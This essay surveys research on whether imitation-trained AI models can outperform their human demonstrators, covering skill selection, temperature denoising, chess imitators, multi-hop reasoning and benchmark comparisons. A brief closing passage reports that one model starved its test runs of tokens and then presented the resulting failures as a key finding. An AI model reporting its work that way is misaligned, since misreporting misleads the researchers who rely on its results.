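The sum can be positive even if one of the two inequalities is false, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose $a$ scores 0.9 on every subject and writes 80% of the text on each, while $b$ scores 0.5 on every subject. The average product is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, which satisfies the condition, but the imitator scores 0.82, which is lower than $a$'s score. Abreu and colleagues describe the condition as a correlation between writing more and knowing more. That description fits two specialists, but the condition also holds when one person is better at everything and writes more about everything. For the imitator to outscore both people, each must be better than the other on some subjects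 and write enough of the text on those subjects.

### An experiment with invented facts

To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues needed facts that no model had already seen. They took a network of facts derived from Wikidata, an online database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. A typical fact is that Glyndorath's country of citizenship is Crystalia. They then divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, each a possible area of expertise.

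Each simulated demonstrator knew either 1% or 10% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, with accuracy that varied by cluster. The demonstrators wrote a million short paragraphs, each about one person, place or other item in the network. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

A setting $\alpha$ controlled how closely the demonstrators kept to what they knew. When a fact came up, a demonstrator with accuracy $s$ in that cluster wrote it down with probability

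$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, demonstrators never wrote about clusters in which they knew nothing. At $\alpha = 0.8$, they wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up in those clusters and got them all wrong.

With enough demonstrators, the model reached near-perfect accuracy, even when each demonstrator knew only 1% of the facts. The group has to be large so that someone in it knows each fact. If 100 demonstrators each knew a random 1%, more than a third of the facts would be unknown to all of them. With 1,000 demonstrators, almost every fact would be known to at least one.

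Accuracy consistently rose as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1. A simplified version of the set-up shows why such a small change matters. Suppose that each of 1,000 demonstrators knows everything in 1% of the network and nothing elsewhere. About 10 of them know any given fact. At $\alpha = 1$, only those 10 write about it, so everything the model reads about it is true. At $\alpha = 0.8$, each of the other 990 writes about it a fifth as often as each of the 10 does, so false statements outnumber true ones by about 20 to 1. A perfect imitator would then be right about 5% of the time, which is still five times as often as any one demonstrator.

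The experiment doesn't isolate selection completely, because the model gave its single most probable answer to each question, which isn't exact imitation. This can produce the true answer even when only a minority give it, if the false answers differ from each other. The demonstrators were also much simpler than people. Abreu and colleagues call their controlled set-up limited and ask for tests in more realistic settings.

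### When people write outside their expertise

Cunningham predicts low-quality answers on subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate, such as astrology and other pseudosciences, conspiracy theories, and partisan politics. In 2023, he found that GPT-4 answered a question about the characteristics of Virgos with a matter-of-fact list of traits. These subjects correspond to the top rows of the table, where specialists write less than half of the text and the imitator does worse than the average person.

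Even without a talkative majority, the benefit disappears if everyone writes about everything. In Cunningham's formal model, two people each observe the answers to different questions. If they write down only what they observed, a computer trained on their text outperforms both. If they also write down their guesses about everything else, he conjectures that the computer will learn the average of their beliefs. On a question where one person knows the answer is 100 and the other guesses 60, it would answer 80 and so do worse than the person who knew. He concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know.

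Robot training often lacks this protection. An operator who demonstrates a whole task also demonstrates the parts they do badly. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, tried to recover the missing information by estimating where each demonstrator is skilled. Their method knows who performed each action, but not how good anyone is. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ behaves as follows:

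$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, $\rho_i(s)$ is demonstrator $i$'s expertise in situation $s$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. A demonstrator acts ideally when their expertise is 1 and randomly when it is 0. Training estimates the ideal policy and each demonstrator's expertise together.

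Beliaev and colleagues tested this on three small simulated tasks: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava through a gap, and walking to a green square. Each of three artificial demonstrators was skilled at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, and the policy trained on their demonstrations earned 0.70. The advantage shrank as the demonstrators became more versatile. When they acted well half the time outside their speciality, the best demonstrator earned 0.90 and the policy earned 0.86.

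This is transcendence by skill selection even though the demonstrators didn't stay within their fields. But the method treats random behaviour as the sign of incompetence, so a demonstrator who made the same mistake every time could pass for an expert. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) continues in this direction by modelling both a demonstrator's overall skill and their skill in a particular situation, assuming that neither is known in advance.

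Mixing demonstrators also makes learning harder for real models, an effect the theorems leave out because they assume unlimited data. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) measures this effect for robot operators of different quality. On one manipulation task, a training set drawn half from better operators and half from worse ones had to be about 13% larger than the separate value of the two halves would predict. Policies trained on one better operator also succeeded more often, under a 25-second limit, than a policy trained on two better operators together. These operators differed in quality and style at one task, so combining them offered much less than combining a lawyer with a chemist would.

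### Cancelling out errors

A perfect imitator draws its answers at random, with the same frequencies as its demonstrators. Developers can change this with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature $\tau$, the model gives answer $y$ with a probability proportional to $\hat f(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. If a model has learned probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three moves, it picks the first move about 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and almost every time at a temperature near zero.

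This change removes both limits on a perfect imitator. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing the most probable answer amounts to a vote among the demonstrators in which the most popular answer wins. If the demonstrators make different mistakes, the vote can be more accurate than any one of them. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill denoising*.

Suppose two chess players each find the right move in a position 45% of the time. The rest of the time, one plays a bad move on the left of the board and the other plays a bad move on the right. In their combined games, the right move appears 45% of the time and each bad move 27.5%. An exact imitator also plays the right move 45% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, which is the right one. It therefore beats both players at the same task, in the same position, and exceeds the per-task bound they set.

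An imitator can outperform its demonstrator even when it learns from only one. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. If there are ten possible answers and the person picks at random 30% of the time, they are right 73% of the time. Each wrong answer appears only 3% of the time, so an imitator that samples at low temperature, which favors the most common answer, is almost always right.

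They also prove that low temperature can combine specialists who all answer every question equally often, the case where exact imitation fails. Take three specialists who are always right in their own field and guess at random among ten answers elsewhere. Each averages 0.4, and so does an exact imitator. But on every question, the exact imitator gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each wrong answer with probability less than 0.07. A low-temperature imitator therefore gets everything right and far exceeds any one specialist. It stays within the per-task bound because each specialist was already perfect in their own field.

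Whether denoising breaks that bound depends on whether the best person's mistakes are consistent or random. The lawyer in the earlier example is right on 90% of legal questions and writes 90% of the text about law. If the lawyer always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, a low-temperature imitator repeats the lawyer's answers and also scores 0.90. If the lawyer instead has a 90% chance of being right on each question, the errors are occasional slips, and the imitator scores 1.00.

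Voting makes answers worse when most people share a mistake, as with astrology. If 40% of the text on a question is right and the other 60% repeats one popular error, an exact imitator is right 40% of the time, but a low-temperature imitator, which favors the most common answer, is almost never right.

### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested denoising with three chess models, which learned from players on the website Lichess rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned only from the written moves and results, without being given the board positions or the rules. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

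At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass their demonstrators, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators at any temperature.

In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's stronger play to that of a beginner who follows the loudest advice from an auditorium full of weak players. Each adviser sometimes blunders, but most don't blunder on the same move. The games fit this explanation. When they lowered the temperature for the model trained on the weakest players, it chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time instead of 23%. By Stockfish's estimate, its chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by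 more than five points in some positions. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad mistakes at a few important moments.

The failure of the 1500 model is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its demonstrators were too much alike. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits, which supports the explanation. But the measurement leaves out most middlegame positions, because they occur only once in the data.

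Later evidence counts against the simpler explanation that all three models reached the limit of what such a small network can do without seeing the board. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took these three models and a fourth of the same size, which had been trained on games without a rating limit, and trained copies of each on grandmasters' games. The copies of the fourth model played clearly better, so size alone doesn't limit such models to the level of the other three.

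Maia 1, a separate program that imitates Lichess players rated 1100 to 1200, also supports the main result, since it plays at about 1500. Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. They didn't compare those models with the people who wrote their training text, so this is evidence that denoising helps language models, but not that it produces transcendence in them. They also warn that gains from removing errors are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

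Frisoni and colleagues mainly wanted to combine imitators of different grandmasters. They trained one model on each of ten players, joined the five strongest models, and added a router, a component that learns which two to use at each step. Against Stockfish's weakest level, counting a draw as half a win, the original model scored 54%, the best single imitator about 66% and the combination about 69%. The combination also beat versions whose five parts had learned from random portions of the same games, so separating the games by player seems to have helped. The combination gained only about three and a half points over the best single imitator, whose own score varied by more than four points from run to run.

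The combination beat the other imitators, but it did not achieve transcendence. All of these models played far below every one of the grandmasters, whose games had an average rating of 2,817. The single imitators made an illegal move in 13% to 22% of their games, and each of those games counted as a loss.

Abreu and colleagues tested denoising more directly with their fictional facts. This time none of the 100 demonstrators specialised. Each knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. On a typical fact, about 20 demonstrators agreed on the truth while the other 80 were scattered over many different errors, so the true answer was usually the most common. With the temperature at zero, the trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single demonstrator's.

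If knowing the whole network counts as one task, the model broke the per-task bound, because it reached over 80% compared with 20% for each demonstrator. It didn't break the bound if each fact counts as a separate task, since practically every fact was already known to at least one of the 100 people.

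## Why the per-task bound depends on how tasks are divided

The ambiguity over what counts as one task also arises outside networks of invented facts. The per-task bound compares scores on a list of tasks, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the list.

Suppose the scores of the lawyer, the chemist, the programmer and Model A are their percentage chances of getting a piece of work right. A company that wants to sell a new compound needs a sound patent, a synthesis that works and software that runs the equipment correctly, and the project fails if any one of these fails. If the three parts succeed or fail independently, Model A has a 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.93, or about 69%, chance of completing the project. The lawyer working alone has a chance of 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 5%, and the chemist and the programmer have about 6% each.

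So Model A does slightly worse than a specialist on every part, yet is more than ten times as likely as any one person to complete the whole project. The project is a *cross-expertise task*, meaning that it needs a combination of knowledge or skills that no single demonstrator has. A team of the three specialists would succeed about 73% of the time if nothing went wrong when they combined their work.

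For a job that needs every part to succeed, the per-task bound on the whole job is

$$\prod_t m(t) \le \max_i \prod_t s_i(t)$$

The right-hand side is limited to one person for all the parts, so the bound can hold on each part and still fail here. The profile form avoids this problem because a person who matches or beats the model on every part also matches or beats it on the product, leaving aside tiredness and lack of time.

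Dividing work more finely makes the per-task bound easier to satisfy. If each task is the choice of a single word, a model would satisfy the bound no matter what book it wrote, because anyone who can type could have typed any word in it. If the whole list is instead treated as one task, scored by the mean over everything on the list, the per-task bound is the same inequality as the average form of the per-person bound.

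Units of work that seem natural, such as reviewing a lease, tend to end where one person's training ends. A list of tasks drawn from job descriptions or examinations will therefore mostly contain tasks that one person can do. It will leave out many tasks that need several kinds of expertise, because nobody does them alone, and an imitator of many specialists is most likely to beat everyone on those tasks.

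### An answer that neither person had

Cunningham gives a small example of a question that a computer can answer exactly and no human can. There are three unknown numbers, which he calls weights. Each question attaches a plus or minus sign to each weight, and the answer is the total. Two people each observe the answers to two questions. Suppose the weights are 5, 2 and 1:

| Question | Answer | Who observed it |
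|---|---|---|
| $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$ | 8 | Both people |
| $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$ | 4 | Person A |
| $w_1 + w_2 - w_3$ | 6 | Person B |
| $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$ | 2 | Nobody |

Person A's two answers differ by 4, which is twice $w_2$, so A learns that $w_2$ is 2. But A knows only that the other two weights add up to 6. People in this model have no reason to expect one weight to be larger than another, so A splits the 6 evenly and answers the last question with 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. Person B learns that $w_3$ is 1, splits the remaining 7 evenly and answers −1. A computer with both records can work out all three weights and give the right answer, 2. It doesn't get there by cancelling out the two people's errors, since averaging their guesses would give −1.5.

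A could find $w_2$, B could find $w_3$, and either could do the remaining arithmetic. If each of these steps counts as a task, the computer only ties with the best person on each, but if the last question counts as the task, it beats both people. Abreu and colleagues call this route to transcendence *skill generalization*, which means combining what different demonstrators know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

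The example favours the computer, which assumes from the start that answers are signed sums of fixed weights. If it assumed the wrong kind of rule, it could get a wrong answer from the pooled record.

Cunningham's real-world candidate is translation between two languages with no common speaker. He had seen no confirmation that models can do this, but later in the same post he cites it as something they visibly do, which goes further than his evidence. His closest evidence is that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, did fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training words. He infers that it could answer questions whose answers no Catalan speaker knows. That seems doubtful, since Catalan has millions of speakers, including specialists in many subjects.

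Confirming the translation case would take more than one person, because nobody could read both the original and the result. Two bilingual people could each translate one of the texts into English, and a third person could compare the English versions. A model might also translate by way of English. In that case, some human translator could do each half of its work, though none could do both.

People have combined separate bodies of knowledge like this without a language model. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson argued that published research can imply conclusions that nobody has drawn, because the premises appear in literatures whose readers don't overlap. His best-known case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous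 and platelets less prone to clump. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's often had unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might help. In a small controlled trial published in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah found that it helped patients with the primary form of the condition, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

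If the public record contains answers that nobody knows, a model trained on it may be able to find them. But Swanson found this one himself, by reading. With a library and enough time, one person can do some cross-expertise tasks, particularly those that depend on a few facts rather than years of practice, though it is hard to know which papers to read together.

### Changing experts partway

A perfect imitator can't beat the best demonstrator on any question if each answer comes whole from one demonstrator. But a language model writes one token at a time, and can continue one sentence as a chemist would and the next as a lawyer would. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, studied what a learner can gain by switching experts partway through a task.

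Their setting is a series of decisions, as in a game. Let $V^k(s)$ be the total reward that expert $k$ would earn on average by taking over in situation $s$ and continuing to the end. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, define two standards that a learner might try to match. One is the single best expert, whose average reward from the start is highest. The other is a policy that follows whichever expert has the highest $V^k(s)$ in the current situation and chooses again after every move. Even if the policy could choose only once, at the start, it would do at least as well as the single best expert:

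$$\max_k \mathbb{E}_s\left[V^k(s)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_k V^k(s)\right]$$

On the left, one expert has to handle every starting situation, while on the right, each situation can have a different expert. The per-person and per-task bounds differ by the same change of order.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy choosing an expert afresh after every move does at least as well as the best expert from every situation, not only on average. The idea is to work backwards from the last move. There, the switching policy does what the best expert would do, so it earns the same reward. If the chemist is the best expert one move earlier, the policy makes the chemist's move. From the next situation, it does at least as well as every expert, including the chemist, so its total is at least what the chemist would have earned. The same argument applies at each earlier move.

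The gain can be large. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, one expert always goes left and the other always goes right, and each earns 1/2. Switching between them once can earn 3/4, and switching twice can earn 1, the highest reward possible. A game of three moves with these payoffs fits their description:

| Moves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Left, left, left | 1/2 |
| Right, right, right | 1/2 |
| Left, right, right | 3/4 |
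| Left, right, left | 1 |
| Any other sequence | 0 |

The two experts are tied at the start. Suppose the policy breaks the tie by going left. From there the left expert would finish with 1/2 and the right expert with 3/4, so the policy follows the right expert. After that move, the left expert would finish with 1 and the right expert with 3/4, so the policy switches back to the left expert and earns 1. If it had gone right at the start, it would have stayed with the right expert and earned 1/2, the same as either expert alone. A policy that looks one move ahead would go left, because the better expert from there would finish with 3/4, compared with 1/2 after a move to the right.

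The policy only makes moves that at least one of the experts would make, yet it earns twice as much as either of them over the whole game. It therefore stays within the per-task bound if each move counts as a task, but exceeds it if the whole game is the task.

But imitation alone wouldn't find this policy. Cheng and colleagues attribute their improvement over the experts to information about rewards, which behaviour cloning doesn't use. Their learner plays part of a game, hands over to an expert and sees the final reward, so it can estimate which expert does best from each point in the game. An imitator with only the two experts' recorded games would have seen only all-left and all-right, so it would copy one or the other and earn 1/2. To gain from switching, an imitator needs some other sign of whom to follow at each step. In writing, the subject of the step can be that sign, as in skill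 selection.

### Two facts from two specialists

Abreu and colleagues tested skill generalization with their fictional facts, using *two-hop questions* such as "Who is the spouse of the president of Crystalia?" Answering this requires one fact to identify the president and another to identify the spouse. In the test questions, the two facts belonged to different areas of expertise. Each simulated demonstrator knew only one area and wrote only true things about it, so no demonstrator could answer these questions.

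They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it the form of a two-hop question, they added 80,000 worked answers in which both facts came from the same area. The model then recalled single facts almost perfectly. They compared its two-hop accuracy with that of a shortcut that ignores the first fact and always gives the most common answer of the right kind, such as the most common country for a question about citizenship.

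| | Both facts from one area | Facts from two areas |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 15% | 20% |
| Model, standard training | 70% | 34% |
| Model, facts phrased in varied ways | 79% | 37% |
| Model, intermediate step written out | 92% | 62% |

The first column covers questions that the researchers kept out of training. Even 34% exceeds the per-task bound set by the model's demonstrators, since all of them would have scored zero without guessing. But it is only 14 points above the shortcut's score, and less than half the model's score when both facts came from one area.

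Abreu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better. A model can store the answer to each two-hop question separately, or it can store single facts and a general rule for joining them. With $|D|$ two-hop examples, $|F|$ single facts and a fixed cost $\kappa$ for the rule, joining takes no more storage than memorizing when

$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa$$

A learner biased toward the simplest solution would then join facts, and could do so across areas of expertise. The experiment had about 54,500 facts and up to 80,000 examples, so the condition held unless the rule took as much storage as some 25,000 facts. Yet accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples, without the sudden jump that a switch from memorizing to joining would produce. Training evidently doesn't lead to the simplest solution as reliably as the theory assumes.

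Having the model write out the intermediate step, naming the president before the spouse, helped far more than varying the phrasing did. Abreu and colleagues remark that this turns skill generalization into skill selection. The model can name the president as a specialist on Crystalia would, then the spouse as a specialist on the president would.

When at least one demonstrator knows the answer to each step of a question, a model that writes out its steps can reach a conclusion that none of its demonstrators could have reached. It needs no ability beyond skill selection to do so. If each line counts as a task, the model stays within the per-task bound, and a different expert could check each line, but if the whole question counts as the task, the model exceeds the bound.

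### Knowing both facts and failing to join them

An accuracy of 62% is still low for a model that recalls single facts almost perfectly, and much larger models have similar trouble without written steps. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as the year in which the director of *Jaws* was born, with reasoning switched off so that they had to answer at once. It used only questions for which the model had already shown that it knew each separate fact. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and no more than 12% of four-hop questions. When the prompt contained the needed facts, with invented names and irrelevant facts mixed in, all three answered every two-hop question correctly.

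The models could therefore combine two facts easily when both were in their input. Writing out a step has much the same effect, because it adds the first result to the model's input.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four language models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. When the two facts were in separate documents, the models recalled each one perfectly but did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born and made to answer without writing out the steps. They did well when they could write out the steps, and they could also answer without doing so if both facts had appeared in the same training document.

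This is discouraging for cross-expertise tasks, since facts that only different specialists know will usually be in different documents. But a model that learned during this extra training that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, because it had already learned about Python in its original training. Balesni and colleagues warn against treating the failures with invented facts as a fundamental limit.

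Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a small model that they trained from scratch. The model learned every fact individually, but saw only some of them in two-hop examples. It later answered new two-hop questions correctly only if it had already seen the second fact in such examples. The early layers worked out the linking item correctly even when the model failed. The later layers then had to look up the second fact, but learning individual facts had mostly taught them to pass on an answer that the early layers had already found. Running the input through the same layers twice greatly reduced the problem.

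This may explain part of the drop from 70% to 34% in Abreu and colleagues' experiment. Their model was given two-hop examples only within one area, so a fact near the edge of an area might never have been the second fact in any example.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Changing how the model stored a single fact raised its accuracy on two-hop questions that relied on that fact from 75% to 89%, while ordinary training on the same text lowered it to 57%. The repair worked only one fact at a time, so it doesn't give a model a general ability to combine facts it knows.

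Some evidence also suggests that imitation is a poor way to learn this skill. Earlier laboratory studies often trained models to predict only the final answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on every token and tested them on questions whose linking item had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard model answered almost none of them. Two versions of a new design answered nearly all of them after training on answers alone. When Zhang and Chen trained the new design on every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it retained both facts.

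*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports weak results for models given only the imitation stage of training, even when the facts were in the prompt. The question was seven short sentences long and had three possible answers. No model with up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50% accuracy, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

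Larger and newer models do much better. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning, while the older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. No model he tested did much better than chance at four hops. Later that year, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put the limit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four or five hops, even with some fairly obscure facts, compared with two or three for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers trained these models by reward as well as imitation, so the results show that the difficulty isn't permanent, but they don't show that imitation alone can overcome it.

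Many of Greenblatt's questions cross fields. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year that equals 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A chemist may know that the number is 37, and a literary scholar may know that Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937. The test measures whether a model can combine such facts at all. Anyone with an encyclopedia could find the answer in a few minutes, so a model that gets it right hasn't exceeded what a person can do.

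Two-hop questions also leave out what made Swanson's discovery difficult. Their wording specifies which facts to find and join, first the president and then the spouse. Nobody had asked Swanson what fish oil would do for patients with Raynaud's syndrome. He had to notice that two separate literatures both dealt with blood viscosity. A model could answer every two-hop question correctly and still never suggest a connection that nobody had asked about.

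## What language models show about each bound

Researchers often compare language models with people, but seldom to test a ceiling on imitation. What a comparison shows about the ceiling depends on whose scores represent human ability, whether developers trained the model by imitation alone, and how many tasks are compared. With one task, the per-task bound and both forms of the per-person bound all mean that the model does no better than the best person, so a model can't break one without breaking the others.

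### Guessing the next word

Imitation trains a language model to predict the next token of human writing, so a base model should be strongest at that task. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a game in which people worked through a random passage of web text, guessing each token before they saw it. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same collection of text. GPT-Neo-125M, a base model with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

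A second game had 54 people estimate how likely one token was compared with another, because a model learns probabilities and not just a best guess. People again did worse than GPT-2, a small model, although some found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues think poor calibration explains part of the result.

So imitation alone can exceed the per-task bound, at least the one set by these players. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best humans would very probably lose to much larger ones.

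However, this result is weak evidence about how well the models write. Writing requires choosing only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires estimating the probability of all the plausible ones, including clumsy ones. GPT-2 predicted text better than people did, but people wrote more coherent text.

Some of the models' advantage probably comes from breadth of knowledge. Random web passages cover many subjects, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that the result may partly reflect how much general knowledge a model can store. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, a filter that also removes many rare names. The game also gave people passages at random, though a lawyer would be harder to beat at guessing the next word of a lease than of a football report.

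### Predicting results in neuroscience

BrainBench is a prediction test that matters more to working scientists. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The test-taker must pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers treated the version to which a model gave the higher probability per token as its choice.

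The 15 models averaged 81.4%. The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. When Luo and colleagues counted only the 20% of responses with the highest self-rated expertise on the question, the human score rose to 66.2%.

Further training can't explain the models' success, because base models did better than versions tuned for conversation. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out the test abstracts, and it also beat the experts.

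Papers, like Brahe's journal of the position of Mars, mostly record what happened rather than what someone expected, so the models weren't reproducing scientists' guesses. The questions that were hard for models were mostly different from those that were hard for people. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that even models trained on text in reverse order did well, so the skill doesn't seem to depend on reading a paper as a scientist would.

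BrainBench is good evidence that base models beat the typical expert, but the bounds concern the best one. The 66.2% figure doesn't measure the best expert's accuracy, since it combines different people's answers to different questions, and people who rate themselves highly aren't always the most accurate. If the 171 experts' true accuracy followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, the best of them would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average and would do about as well as the average model. That much variation is quite possible, so the results may be consistent with the bounds.

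### Human scores that belong to no one person

A test has to cover many subjects to separate the two bounds. The "human score" on such a test often combines the results of different people, so a model that scores below it may still outscore every individual.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The paper estimates that experts would score 89.8%. This figure is based on 95th-percentile human scores on the real examinations behind the questions, where available, and on educated guesses elsewhere. The estimate is therefore for a group of experts, with a different member taking each examination. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%.

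DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek later made R1-Zero, scored 87.1% on MMLU (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), slightly below the committee. But a person who scored 95% in ten of the subjects and 50% in the other 47 would average only 58%. To match the model, they would need about 85% in the 47 subjects outside their expertise. Model A showed the same pattern, coming close to each specialist and far exceeding any one of them on average. The DeepSeek score is some of the best evidence that imitation alone can produce this pattern in a real language model, though the questions circulate online and the model may have seen some of them in training.

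People might close some of the gap with reference works, but *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) suggests they wouldn't close much of it on hard questions. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. If the three fields had equal numbers of questions, a specialist in one of them would average about 44% on the whole test. A model that scored 55% in every field would do worse than the typical specialist in each, but better than a typical specialist who took the whole test.

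ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has both a collective and an individual human score. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, so the human panel as a whole scores 100%. The average member of the panel scored 60%.

| Test | Score combined from different people | Comparison for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8% (estimate) | 34.5%, untrained online workers |
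| GPQA | 65%, experts in their own field | 34%, skilled people outside their field |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100%, whole panel | 60%, average panel member |

A model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would beat the average member of the human panel and lose to the panel as a whole, but the score would not show whether it beat the best single member. If each puzzle counts as a task, no model can break the per-task bound on this test, because each puzzle has been solved by at least one person. On MMLU and GPQA, a model could exceed the combined human score without breaking the per-task bound, because that score reflects a strong or typical expert in each field, not the best one.

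The two bounds are especially far apart on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. Its only complete set of human answers is the answer key, which nearly a thousand contributors supplied. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. That is well below the contributors as a group, but well above the roughly 41% that a mathematician would score by answering every mathematics question and nothing else, which is already more than any real mathematician could do.

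Some newer tests compare how efficiently models and people work. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that the test-taker must explore. On 96% of the levels, the model needed fewer actions than the ARC Prize Foundation's human baseline.

These scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra don't come from imitation alone, so they show how far current systems have passed the per-person bound but not how much of that came from copying people. The MMLU score of DeepSeek's base model is more informative about imitation alone, even though it is two years old.

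### Broad models that professionals still beat

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it roughly measures breadth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set the index's record with a score of 174. Six days later, Epoch AI published test results that support the opposite conclusion.

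Epoch had been trying to find out whether AI could do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against what they expect of a human colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

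Some of the failures were basic mistakes, even by the standards of a junior researcher. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one. The models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgment.

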